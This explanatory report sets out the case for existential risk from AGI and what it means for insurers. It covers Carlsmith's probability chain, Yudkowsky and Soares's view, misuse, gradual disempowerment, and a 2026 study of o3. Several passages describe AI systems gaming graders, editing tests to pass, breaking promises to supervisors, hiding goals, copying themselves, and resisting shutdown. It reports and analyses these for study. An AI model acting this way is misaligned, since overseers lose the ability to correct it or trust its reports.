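# Existential risk from AGI as a reason for insurers and other institutions to act on AI safety

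## What do AGI, existential risk and insurability mean?

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence is the possibility that AI systems at least as capable as people will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Some AI researchers, company heads and officials consider this a real danger within years or decades. Others think the danger is remote or the idea is confused. For most of the debate's history, only philosophers and computer scientists took part, and nobody with money at stake had to take a position. But insurers now cover businesses that hand work over to AI systems, investors own shares in the companies that build those systems, and both groups have begun to see the word "extinction" in trade papers and securities filings.

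Insurers could never pay a claim for human extinction, because neither they nor the claimants would survive it. They may still have reasons to care about what leads to it. Judging those reasons requires some terms from AI safety and insurance, which occasionally use the same word for very different things.

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, such as analyzing data, writing and programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly these words. The report is a synthesis of research with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organizations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, gives nearly the same definition. Its co-authors include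 staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon.

Researchers disagree about how to define and measure AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring AI systems with the test batteries psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

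The dispute over AGI gained practical importance in September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that its new model Astra was AGI or close to it. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that researchers disagree. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before the companies took up the term, says a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first. Separating generality from level of ability resolves some of this disagreement. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate. The argument about existential risk requires a system that is both general and highly capable, because a capable but narrow system has few ways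 to take over anything by itself, and the people who run a general but weak one can overpower it.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Nobody has shown that AI ability must stop at the human level, and most of the worry about extinction is about systems well beyond that level. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

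Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The intentions of developers, users and society at large can conflict, which raises the question of whose should count. A misaligned system competently pursues something other than what people wanted, and it need not be malicious or conscious to do so. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes in ways that people can no longer correct. Bengio and colleagues also include cases in which regaining control is possible but extremely costly, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole taxonomy on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The distinction matters here too, because people can still regain control in the first case, even if doing so is ruinously expensive.

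### Existential risk, and disasters that people survive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard meaning. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

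Bostrom used "terminal" for more than death, counting a lifetime prison sentence as a terminal outcome for one person and permanent enslavement as one for a people. An existential risk is the risk of a terminal outcome for the species, one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defined an existential risk more briefly, as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord divided such outcomes into a world without humans, a world whose civilization has collapsed beyond recovery, and a world with civilization intact but locked into a terrible form. A new dark age does not qualify if people eventually recover from it. If AI replaced humanity and then flourished, someone reading Bostrom's definition literally could say that nothing existential had happened, since AI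 would also be intelligent life from Earth. Ord's definition refers specifically to humanity, although Convergence Analysis pointed out in *Are existential risks just about humanity* that Ord did not mean to dismiss animals or humanity's successors. From here on, "existential risk" means a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's potential.

In Bostrom's example of extinction by AI, someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

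Permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. AI systems could run the economy, the armies and the ministries while people lived on, perhaps even comfortably, but no vote, strike or war could ever again change society's direction.

A pandemic modeled by Lloyd's (2024), the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies is an example of a survivable disaster. The global economy loses $13.6 trillion over five years, or $41.7 trillion in the most severe version. That would be horrible, but there would still be people to rebuild, file lawsuits and buy insurance.

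Probabilities of AI catastrophe are degrees of belief, held by people who have no record of past cases to count. "Risk" in this sense depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later knowledge showed that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because people had to decide based on what they knew then.

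### How a pool of houses works

Insurers prefer to have the record. Suppose 100 families each own a house worth $300,000, and each house has a 1 percent chance of burning down in any year, whatever happens to the others. That 1 percent is an annual hazard: the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. (Small hazards add up. At 1 percent a year, the chance over fifty years is about 40 percent.)

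A family on its own has a small chance of ruin. An insurer that covers all 100 houses expects one fire a year, or $300,000 in claims, which comes to $3,000 a house. The price each family pays in advance is the premium. The most the insurer will pay on a policy is the limit, here $300,000, so a family whose house would cost $350,000 to rebuild pays the last $50,000 itself.

A premium of exactly $3,000 would not be enough, because the number of fires varies from year to year. In about one year in four, two or more houses burn. Insurance regulators typically want an insurer to be able to survive a once-in-200-years loss, which for this pool means paying for four fires. Premiums cover one, so investors must put up capital for the other three, which is $900,000, or $9,000 a house. If they want a return of 10 percent a year and running costs are $300 a house, the premium rises to $4,200.

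With 10,000 such houses, the insurer expects 100 fires and has to prepare for about 127. It therefore needs only about $800 of capital per house, and the premium falls to about $3,400. Insurance is cheap mostly because independent losses average out.

The small insurer can get part of the same benefit through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. It might cover the first two fires itself and pay a reinsurer to cover the third and fourth. The reinsurer makes similar deals in many other towns, where that year was probably ordinary.

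Underwriting is deciding whom to insure, at what price and on what conditions. An underwriter who finds old wiring in a house may charge more to insure it, or require new wiring before covering it. Underwriters also try to limit moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a family with full cover may put off having the chimney swept.

### When every house burns at once

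Suppose the 100 houses were instead all in one dry valley, where a wildfire destroys everything once a century on average. Each house would still have a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, and the average yearly loss would still be $300,000. An insurer looking at any one policy would notice no difference.

But in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year 100 families claim $30 million from an insurer that has prepared for $1.2 million. It can pay four cents on the dollar. To be safe it would need capital close to the full value of every house:

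| Pool | Fires to prepare for | Capital per house | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 houses, separate fires | 4 | $9,000 | $4,200 |
| 10,000 houses, separate fires | About 127 | About $800 | About $3,400 |
| 100 houses, one wildfire | 100 | $297,000 | $33,000 |

Few families would pay $33,000 a year to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $300,000. Selling more policies in the same valley doesn't help, because the same fire would burn the new houses too. Reinsurance helps if the other houses the reinsurer covers are in distant valleys.

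Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one event triggers claims on many policies at once. It is the main reason AI worries them, independent of any risk of extinction. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80 percent of business AI deployments depend on three model providers. A defect in a single model could therefore affect thousands of firms at once, including firms in different countries and industries whose risks seem unrelated.

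If the insurer in the burned valley wrote its policies without considering wildfire and must pay anyway, it had silent coverage, which is cover for a loss it never priced. Next year it will probably add an exclusion, wording that removes wildfire from the policy, and the families will carry the risk themselves. Suppose a power company's fallen line started the fire, and the company owes $30 million in damages but has only $5 million in assets. The company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages, so the threat of a lawsuit for the remaining $25 million gives it little reason to maintain its lines. A government backstop is a promise the state makes in advance to cover losses above what private insurers can bear.

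Insurability is the degree to which an insurer can feasibly cover a risk at a premium that customers will pay. Independence between losses is only one of the formal criteria.

### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

To an insurer, a catastrophe is a rare loss of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A bad hailstorm can qualify. AI policy writers often use "catastrophic risk" for events that kill great numbers of people, or worse. To avoid confusing the two meanings, Trout and colleagues keep the insurers' definition and call the larger events "societal-scale risks". They define these as losses too large or too correlated for private insurers, with a rule-of-thumb threshold of $50 billion.

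Whether a risk is insurable depends on more than the size of the possible loss. The Insurance Business article *Swiss Re maps London Market's AI, cyber and nat-cat outlook* reports that natural catastrophes cost insurers $107 billion worldwide in 2025, and that the reinsurer Swiss Re's models give roughly a 10 percent chance of a year that costs about $320 billion. The industry plans for such years because the total comes from many fires, storms and floods in different places. A single AI failure that caused $100 billion in claims across thousands of policies at once would be a different kind of problem.

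A societal-scale risk may or may not be existential. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers, whereas the Lloyd's pandemic costs trillions of dollars but humanity survives it. This report uses "insurance catastrophe" for what insurers mean by catastrophe.

### From philosophers to insurers

Samuel Butler, Alan Turing and I. J. Good all raised the idea, though none of them campaigned about it. In 1863, before computers existed, the novelist Butler wrote that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Good, a mathematician, added a mechanism in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. He called this an intelligence explosion.

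Bostrom's 2002 paper tentatively ranked ways that intelligent life could end suddenly. It put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, one place below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the topic a much wider audience, and by 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell were expressing concern in public. In 2020, Ord wrote that advanced AI and biotechnology might endanger humanity in the coming century far more than nuclear war or climate change.

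On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and records that no leader of Meta had signed.

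David Krueger, the researcher who suggested the format, wanted a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a long letter. As a result, the signers committed themselves to no probability, date, mechanism or policy. Their signatures are good evidence that many of the people who know the technology best take extinction seriously as a possibility, but they are not evidence of much else. Some critics suspected the statement was a publicity exercise by companies that gain when the public thinks their products are all-powerful.

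By 2026, existential risk from AI was being discussed in the financial world. Anthropic, preparing to sell shares, warned in its September prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That month Sellers (2026) wrote in an insurance trade publication, in *AI could make humans extinct say researchers*, that the extinction warnings came when the market was already nervous about AI. Two weeks later another insurance trade publication, Insurance Journal, ran Ortutay and Chan (2026), *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk*.

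The insurance industry's studies have mostly considered smaller losses. The Lloyd's Market Association asked respondents to rate four scenarios in which AI leads to claims in lines such as cyber and professional indemnity, and they judged three plausible. In *Beyond p(doom)* (2026), the broker WTW expects most losses to come from ordinary weaknesses such as trusting a model's output too much. The term "p(doom)" is AI researchers' shorthand for the probability of catastrophe. *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026) summarizes a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen on the growing difficulty of pricing AI risks, including older dangers that AI makes worse.

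Trout and colleagues go further. They relay some experts' warning that losing control of advanced AI could, in the extreme case, end in human extinction, and they list loss of control among the risks that would need purpose-built institutions, possibly with a government backstop. The co-authors from insurance companies signed as individuals and did not commit their employers. Still, the paper discusses both extinction and insurance policy limits, a combination that would have been hard to imagine when Bostrom drew up that list in 2002.

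## How could AGI lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of control?

Most arguments that AI could end humanity's future are about loss of control. They differ in detail, but most of them rely on five premises:

1. AI systems will exceed human ability at the tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Developers will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
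3. Training will not reliably give the systems the goals that their developers intended.
4. Most goals give a capable system reason to gain power and to avoid being switched off.
5. People will fail to correct the problem in time.

If all five are true, people will share the planet with systems that are more capable than they are, pursue different goals and resist correction.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a similar argument in six steps and gives each a probability. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The probabilities are rough guesses, as he says, but they make it easy to see which premises affect the conclusion most.

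### More capable systems, and reasons to deploy them

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. The clock in a modern computer chip runs roughly ten million times faster, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that artificial systems could plan, learn and reason much better than people do.

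A common argument for caution is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, not because they are stronger, so people should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. AI developers also decide a great deal about how they make AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

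Carlsmith's argument requires systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain by having power over people. A program that only predicts the weather, however well, lacks the last two properties. The first premise would be false if progress stopped well short of such systems. It would matter less if power depended mostly on slow processes that intelligence can't speed up, such as building factories or running experiments that take months.

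The second premise looks easier to accept, since companies already sell AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It uses "incentive" in a slightly unusual sense. If people will buy tables, and flammable tables are the cheapest to make, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every customer would prefer a fireproof one. Carlsmith mainly doubts whether the work requires systems that plan, since collections of specialized tools might do most of it.

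Competition strengthens the incentive, because a developer that holds back may fall behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, so they have a reason to stress the weakness of anything less. But competition would still strengthen the incentive if their estimate were somewhat off.

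### Training may not produce the intended goals

Developers start a modern AI model with billions of random numbers, called weights. An automated process then adjusts the weights repeatedly so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. Nobody writes the model's behavior line by line. The finished model may be extremely useful, but nobody can identify its goals by reading the weights or give it new ones by editing them by hand.

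Training can go wrong when the measure used for reward is a poor substitute for what people want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded according to how few dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases the measure is fine, but two different goals lead to the same behavior during training and the system learns the wrong one. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

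These are small failures in simple systems. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the whole argument, says that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment it requires. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument depends on a system whose goals are so far off that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to achieve them. Thorstad also thinks that older examples assume an implausibly literal-minded machine. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and to say whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and explained why.

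That answer shows that the model knew what people would want, which isn't enough to refute the argument. A system can understand a rule perfectly and still pursue something else. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will not make it start trying to win. The risk depends on which goals guide a system's actions when it has a real opportunity, and a conversation about a hypothetical opportunity is weak evidence of that.

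The third premise could still be false because a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, not in every conceivable one. Developers can limit its abilities, monitor its behavior and train hard against any power-seeking they observe. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that these measures would help a lot, which is why he gives this premise less than even odds.

### Instrumental convergence

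The fourth premise, that very different goals call for some of the same means, is the one philosophers contest most. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates it with a robot that fetches coffee. Even with no fear of death, the robot would get out of the way of a truck if it recognized that it couldn't deliver the coffee after being crushed.

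The same reasoning applies to being switched off, which would also leave the coffee undelivered. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) listed several such means: staying in operation, preventing changes to one's goals, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. The claim that many different agents will pursue these means is called instrumental convergence.

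In a simple demonstration, OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The agents received no reward for touching the objects, but they learned to seize them and lock them in place because the team that controlled the ramps tended to win.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that seeking power is useful for most goals. They defined the power of a position as, roughly, the reward an agent could collect from there on, averaged over the goals it might have. They showed that positions with more options tend to have more power, and that the best plan for most goals is to keep options open.

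A simplified case shows why. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a room where it can choose among nine other final outcomes. If we give the ten outcomes different scores at random, being off has a one in ten chance of getting the top score. In the other nine cases out of ten, the robot's best plan is to stay on.

Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" outcome with 100 harmless ones, such as counting different flocks of sheep. Once the robot enters this group of outcomes, it can move freely among them but never leave. The top score now falls on one of them about 92 percent of the time, so by the same reasoning most robots would go and count sheep forever. Either developers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting options is not a good guide to what an AI system would do. Thorstad leans toward the second view, and so the theorem supports the premise less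 than it first appears to, especially since developers do not pick an AI system's goals at random from all possible goals.

Thorstad also separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals, which is nearly true by definition. A stronger claim is that the agent will therefore seek power. The strongest, which the argument depends on, is that it will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

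Carlsmith noted that few ordinary people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. They seem unambitious partly because power is hard to get. Tarsney (2025) reached a compatible result with a formal model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney found some truth in instrumental convergence but thought it might predict little, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

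The premise is a weak forecast for an AI model with modest abilities and many people watching it, but a stronger one for a superintelligence. Even then, it depends on the previous premise, because a superintelligence that cared enough about people would leave what belongs to them alone, or at least return it.

### People fail to correct it in time

A misaligned AI system that understood its situation might resist correction by hiding its goals during testing, copying itself to other computers or persuading people to leave it running. Most dangerous technologies do not resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

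But Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", meaning failures serious enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. Developers, customers and governments would all have strong reasons to respond, and other AI systems could help with monitoring if they were trustworthy enough. The fifth premise would be false if failures arrived in roughly increasing order of size and people learned from each. It is most likely to be true if AI capabilities jump suddenly, if early failures stay hidden, or if everyone sees the danger and nobody is willing to stop first.

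### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divides this argument slightly differently, into six steps. He estimates the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have come true.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable, planning, strategically aware systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
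| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is about 5 percent. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised it to more than 10 percent.

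Halving any one of the six factors halves the result, to about 2.6 percent. Only the two factors of 40 percent can be doubled, since doubling any of the others would put it over 100 percent. Doubling either one raises the result to about 10 percent, and doubling both raises it to about 21 percent. Certainty that people will be able to build such systems raises the result only to about 8 percent, and certainty about both of the first two steps raises it to about 10 percent.

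Small changes in the same direction also compound quickly. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five factors gives 12 percent, and subtracting ten gives less than 2 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for all the steps gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also reports that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. The difference between 4 and 6 percent therefore matters little. The calculation is more useful for showing that people disagree mainly about alignment and correction, because those are the steps where reasonable people can differ by a factor of two or more.

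### Does multiplying many steps give too low an answer?

The arithmetic is valid because each probability takes the earlier steps as given. The criticism is that people are bad at estimating such probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, calls the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy.

One reason these estimates can be too low is that people are reluctant to be confident. Someone who never goes above 80 percent for any step will give a five-step story at most a 33 percent chance and a ten-step story at most 11 percent, whatever the story is about. Another reason is that people find it hard to imagine the earlier steps coming true. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, alignment has probably turned out to be hard and governments have probably reacted badly to the first warnings. That should raise the estimate for the next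 step, but a person guessing from today's world may not raise it enough. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He says the figure is a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit the steps. But he points out that some events do require many things to happen, and a short argument can hide this. As a check, he redid the estimate in three steps: a 65 percent chance that such systems become possible, a 35 percent chance that safe ones are much harder to build, and a 20 percent chance that the unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product was again about 5 percent. This is only mild reassurance, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the first answer.

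Other reviewers objected that Carlsmith treated catastrophe as the outcome that requires a chain of events, when one could just as well list the events required for survival. Suppose that survival requires developers to solve alignment, their competitors to adopt the solution and governments to enforce it, with a 70 percent chance of each. Humanity then has about a 34 percent chance of surviving, and the same reluctance to be confident about each step makes the future look worse than it is. Which framing is better depends on whether the world is safe by default, which the two sides dispute.

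There are also reasons to think Carlsmith's number is too high, and he mentions two himself. Detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed, and the people he talks to most about AI mostly worry about it already.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the much stronger claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). MIRI's research leadership similarly thinks the chance of extinction is upward of 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

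In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Evolution favored people who ate energy-rich food, but it produced people who like sweet tastes. Once they had the technology, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no food value. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful might give it some strange preference that matches helpfulness only as long as people are in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to treat people roughly as people treat orangutans. Hardly anyone wishes orangutans harm, but people cut down their forests for the land.

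In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares do not say exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, except in a story. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains their reasoning with Stockfish, a chess program. No one can predict its next move against a human champion, but anyone can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity's fate is a similarly "easy call", even though the details are hard to predict.

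Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Carlsmith in two main ways. First, their book gives no date and is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, whereas Carlsmith's figure includes a 35 percent chance that nobody can build the relevant systems by 2070. This accounts for little of the gap, as the calculation above showed. The larger difference is over how much people can learn from weaker systems. Carlsmith expects warning shots and gives people a reasonable chance of using them. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a sharp break between systems that are too weak to kill everyone and the first one that can. In their view, tests on the weaker systems don't show how that one will behave, and nobody would survive its first failure to correct the mistake.

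In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares put the risk at about 77 percent and thought even that a bit low. His estimates for the three-step version of the argument were 85, 95 and 95 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 65, 35 and 20. They are fairly close on whether the technology will arrive and furthest apart on whether misaligned systems would go on to disempower everyone, where Soares's figure is almost five times as high. Soares would also give much better odds if AGI came after 2070, which suggests he considers alignment very hard to solve quickly rather than impossible.

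Kraus's review argues that the book's confidence is unjustified. Evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could stop it, run tests and change course. Good laboratory security or monitoring by other AI systems might defeat even a superintelligence's brilliant plan. And if ability rises gradually, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI system able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. That reply would be strong if there were good evidence that ability will rise sharply rather than gradually, but there isn't yet good evidence either way. A claim of near-certainty needs such evidence more than a claim of a 5 or 10 percent chance does.

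In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by the time it finishes training. It then steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus found it implausible that a world with such an AI would have no real safety testing or meaningful regulation. The years before such an AI could easily bring job losses, deepfake scams and other disruptions that alarm the public and push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this alarm would help much, because they think humanity responds badly to shocks.

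It is also unclear whether a takeover would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues describe how AI systems might do so deliberately, for example to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of using the planet for something else. Soares defends the view that everyone would die in the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, but one commenter on the essay put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent. The commenter guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by perhaps a billionth or less, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by about a month. If so, an AI that cared even slightly about people might let them live. But it might not give them back any control, in which case the catastrophe would still be existential.

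### Misuse

An AI system that does what its user wants can also be dangerous, if the user wants something terrible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this misuse, and distinguishes it from misalignment and from systemic risks that no single person or AI system causes. The worry is that AI could give a small group abilities that once required many experts and a large budget, such as making biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure.

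Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. An attack would have to reach remote islands, research stations and people who had time to hide, while governments used their own AI to defend against it. Scher and colleagues, who are among the people most worried about AI, think humanity could probably survive misuse.

Existential risk also includes outcomes that humanity survives. For example, a group might use AI to take power and then never lose it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought that considers this likely. In this view, the first country or company whose AI can do AI research keeps extending its lead until it has weapons and defenses that let it disarm its rivals with few losses. It can then maintain its rule indefinitely. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse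 orders, and dictators died. A regime with AI soldiers, AI officials and AI surveillance would have fewer of those weaknesses.

This route assumes that the winner can control its superintelligence, whereas the loss-of-control argument is that it cannot. Solving alignment would therefore reduce the risk of losing control but leave this second risk in place, or even increase it, because a superintelligence is a more useful weapon if its owner can control it. The route fails if several countries stay close enough in AI capability that none can disarm the rest. Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate leaves out catastrophes in which the winner keeps control of its AI, so it does not cover every way that AI could lead to existential catastrophe.

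### Gradual disempowerment

In the last route, people lose control gradually, without an AI rebellion or a malicious actor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. People have influence through their votes and purchases, but also because very little would get done if they all refused to take part.

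AI could gradually remove governments' dependence on their citizens by taking over their jobs. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from companies run by AI, defends itself with autonomous weapons and uses software for its paperwork. A general strike would barely affect it. It might still hold elections and treat its citizens kindly, but it would have less and less practical reason to, and they would have no way to make it do so.

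Competition makes it hard to stop handing tasks to AI, and each decision to do so may be sensible for whoever makes it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions will lose business to one that is faster and cheaper without them, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind one that doesn't. The changes also reinforce one another. As AI-run companies earn more of the money, they can pay for more of the lobbying and media, and the resulting laws and opinions make it easier to hand over the next task.

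At first people might lose influence only in relative terms, since they could be richer than ever while their share of wealth and power shrank. Absolute disempowerment would come later, if they could no longer secure what they need to live. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, and nobody with power would have a strong reason to set any aside for them. In the extreme case, people would die out even if no AI system had ever disobeyed an order.

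Aligning each system with its owner does not solve this problem, because the pressure comes from competition among the owners. But the process would be slow, and much of it would be visible. For a long time people would still have votes, property and the legal power to tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans. The scenario would happen only if people gave these up or used them badly over many years.

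*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, common in gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their place in society. Frontier AI depends on chip factories, power grids, investors and political permission, and mass unemployment or unrest could disrupt any of them. Such a disruption might give people time to recover control, though it would help less if it came after the factories and power grids could run without people.

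## What do today's AI systems show about the danger?

Because there is no superintelligence to test, researchers look for early forms of the problem in current systems. Their findings from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern whether training produces the intended goals, whether models resist oversight, and whether people notice trouble in time. There is now good evidence that training can produce unintended habits, and some evidence that developers are slow to notice. There is much less evidence that current systems seek more power than they need to finish a task.

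### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a large part of modern AI training, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at tasks. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to do what they intend will behave the same as one that aims only for a high score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of its developer. Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned from these that the grader favored one behavior and OpenAI's leadership favored the opposite,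 and the other copy learned the reverse. Any difference in how the two copies then behaved showed whose preferences the model was following.

Most of the preferences were deliberately trivial, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, versions of o3 from later in training followed the grader's preference more often, whether the conflicting preference came from the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between only the users and the leadership, the stage of training made little difference.

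Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents made the late version more honest than the early version when it believed honesty would be rewarded. They did not teach it to lie, since it broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any of them. A model like this is easy to steer while it believes a grader is watching and rewards the right behavior, but it is less trustworthy where nobody is grading or the grader is easy to fool.

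Learning to cheat seems to strengthen models' tendency to shift toward the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks the models could pass by editing the tests. After this training, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and a released model with safety training might behave differently. The method is also somewhat unreliable for measuring whom a model prefers overall. When the researchers tried it on a model they had trained to please users, three of four tests showed a slight preference for the grader. This matters less for the claim that o3 changed during training, because the researchers used the same documents at every stage.

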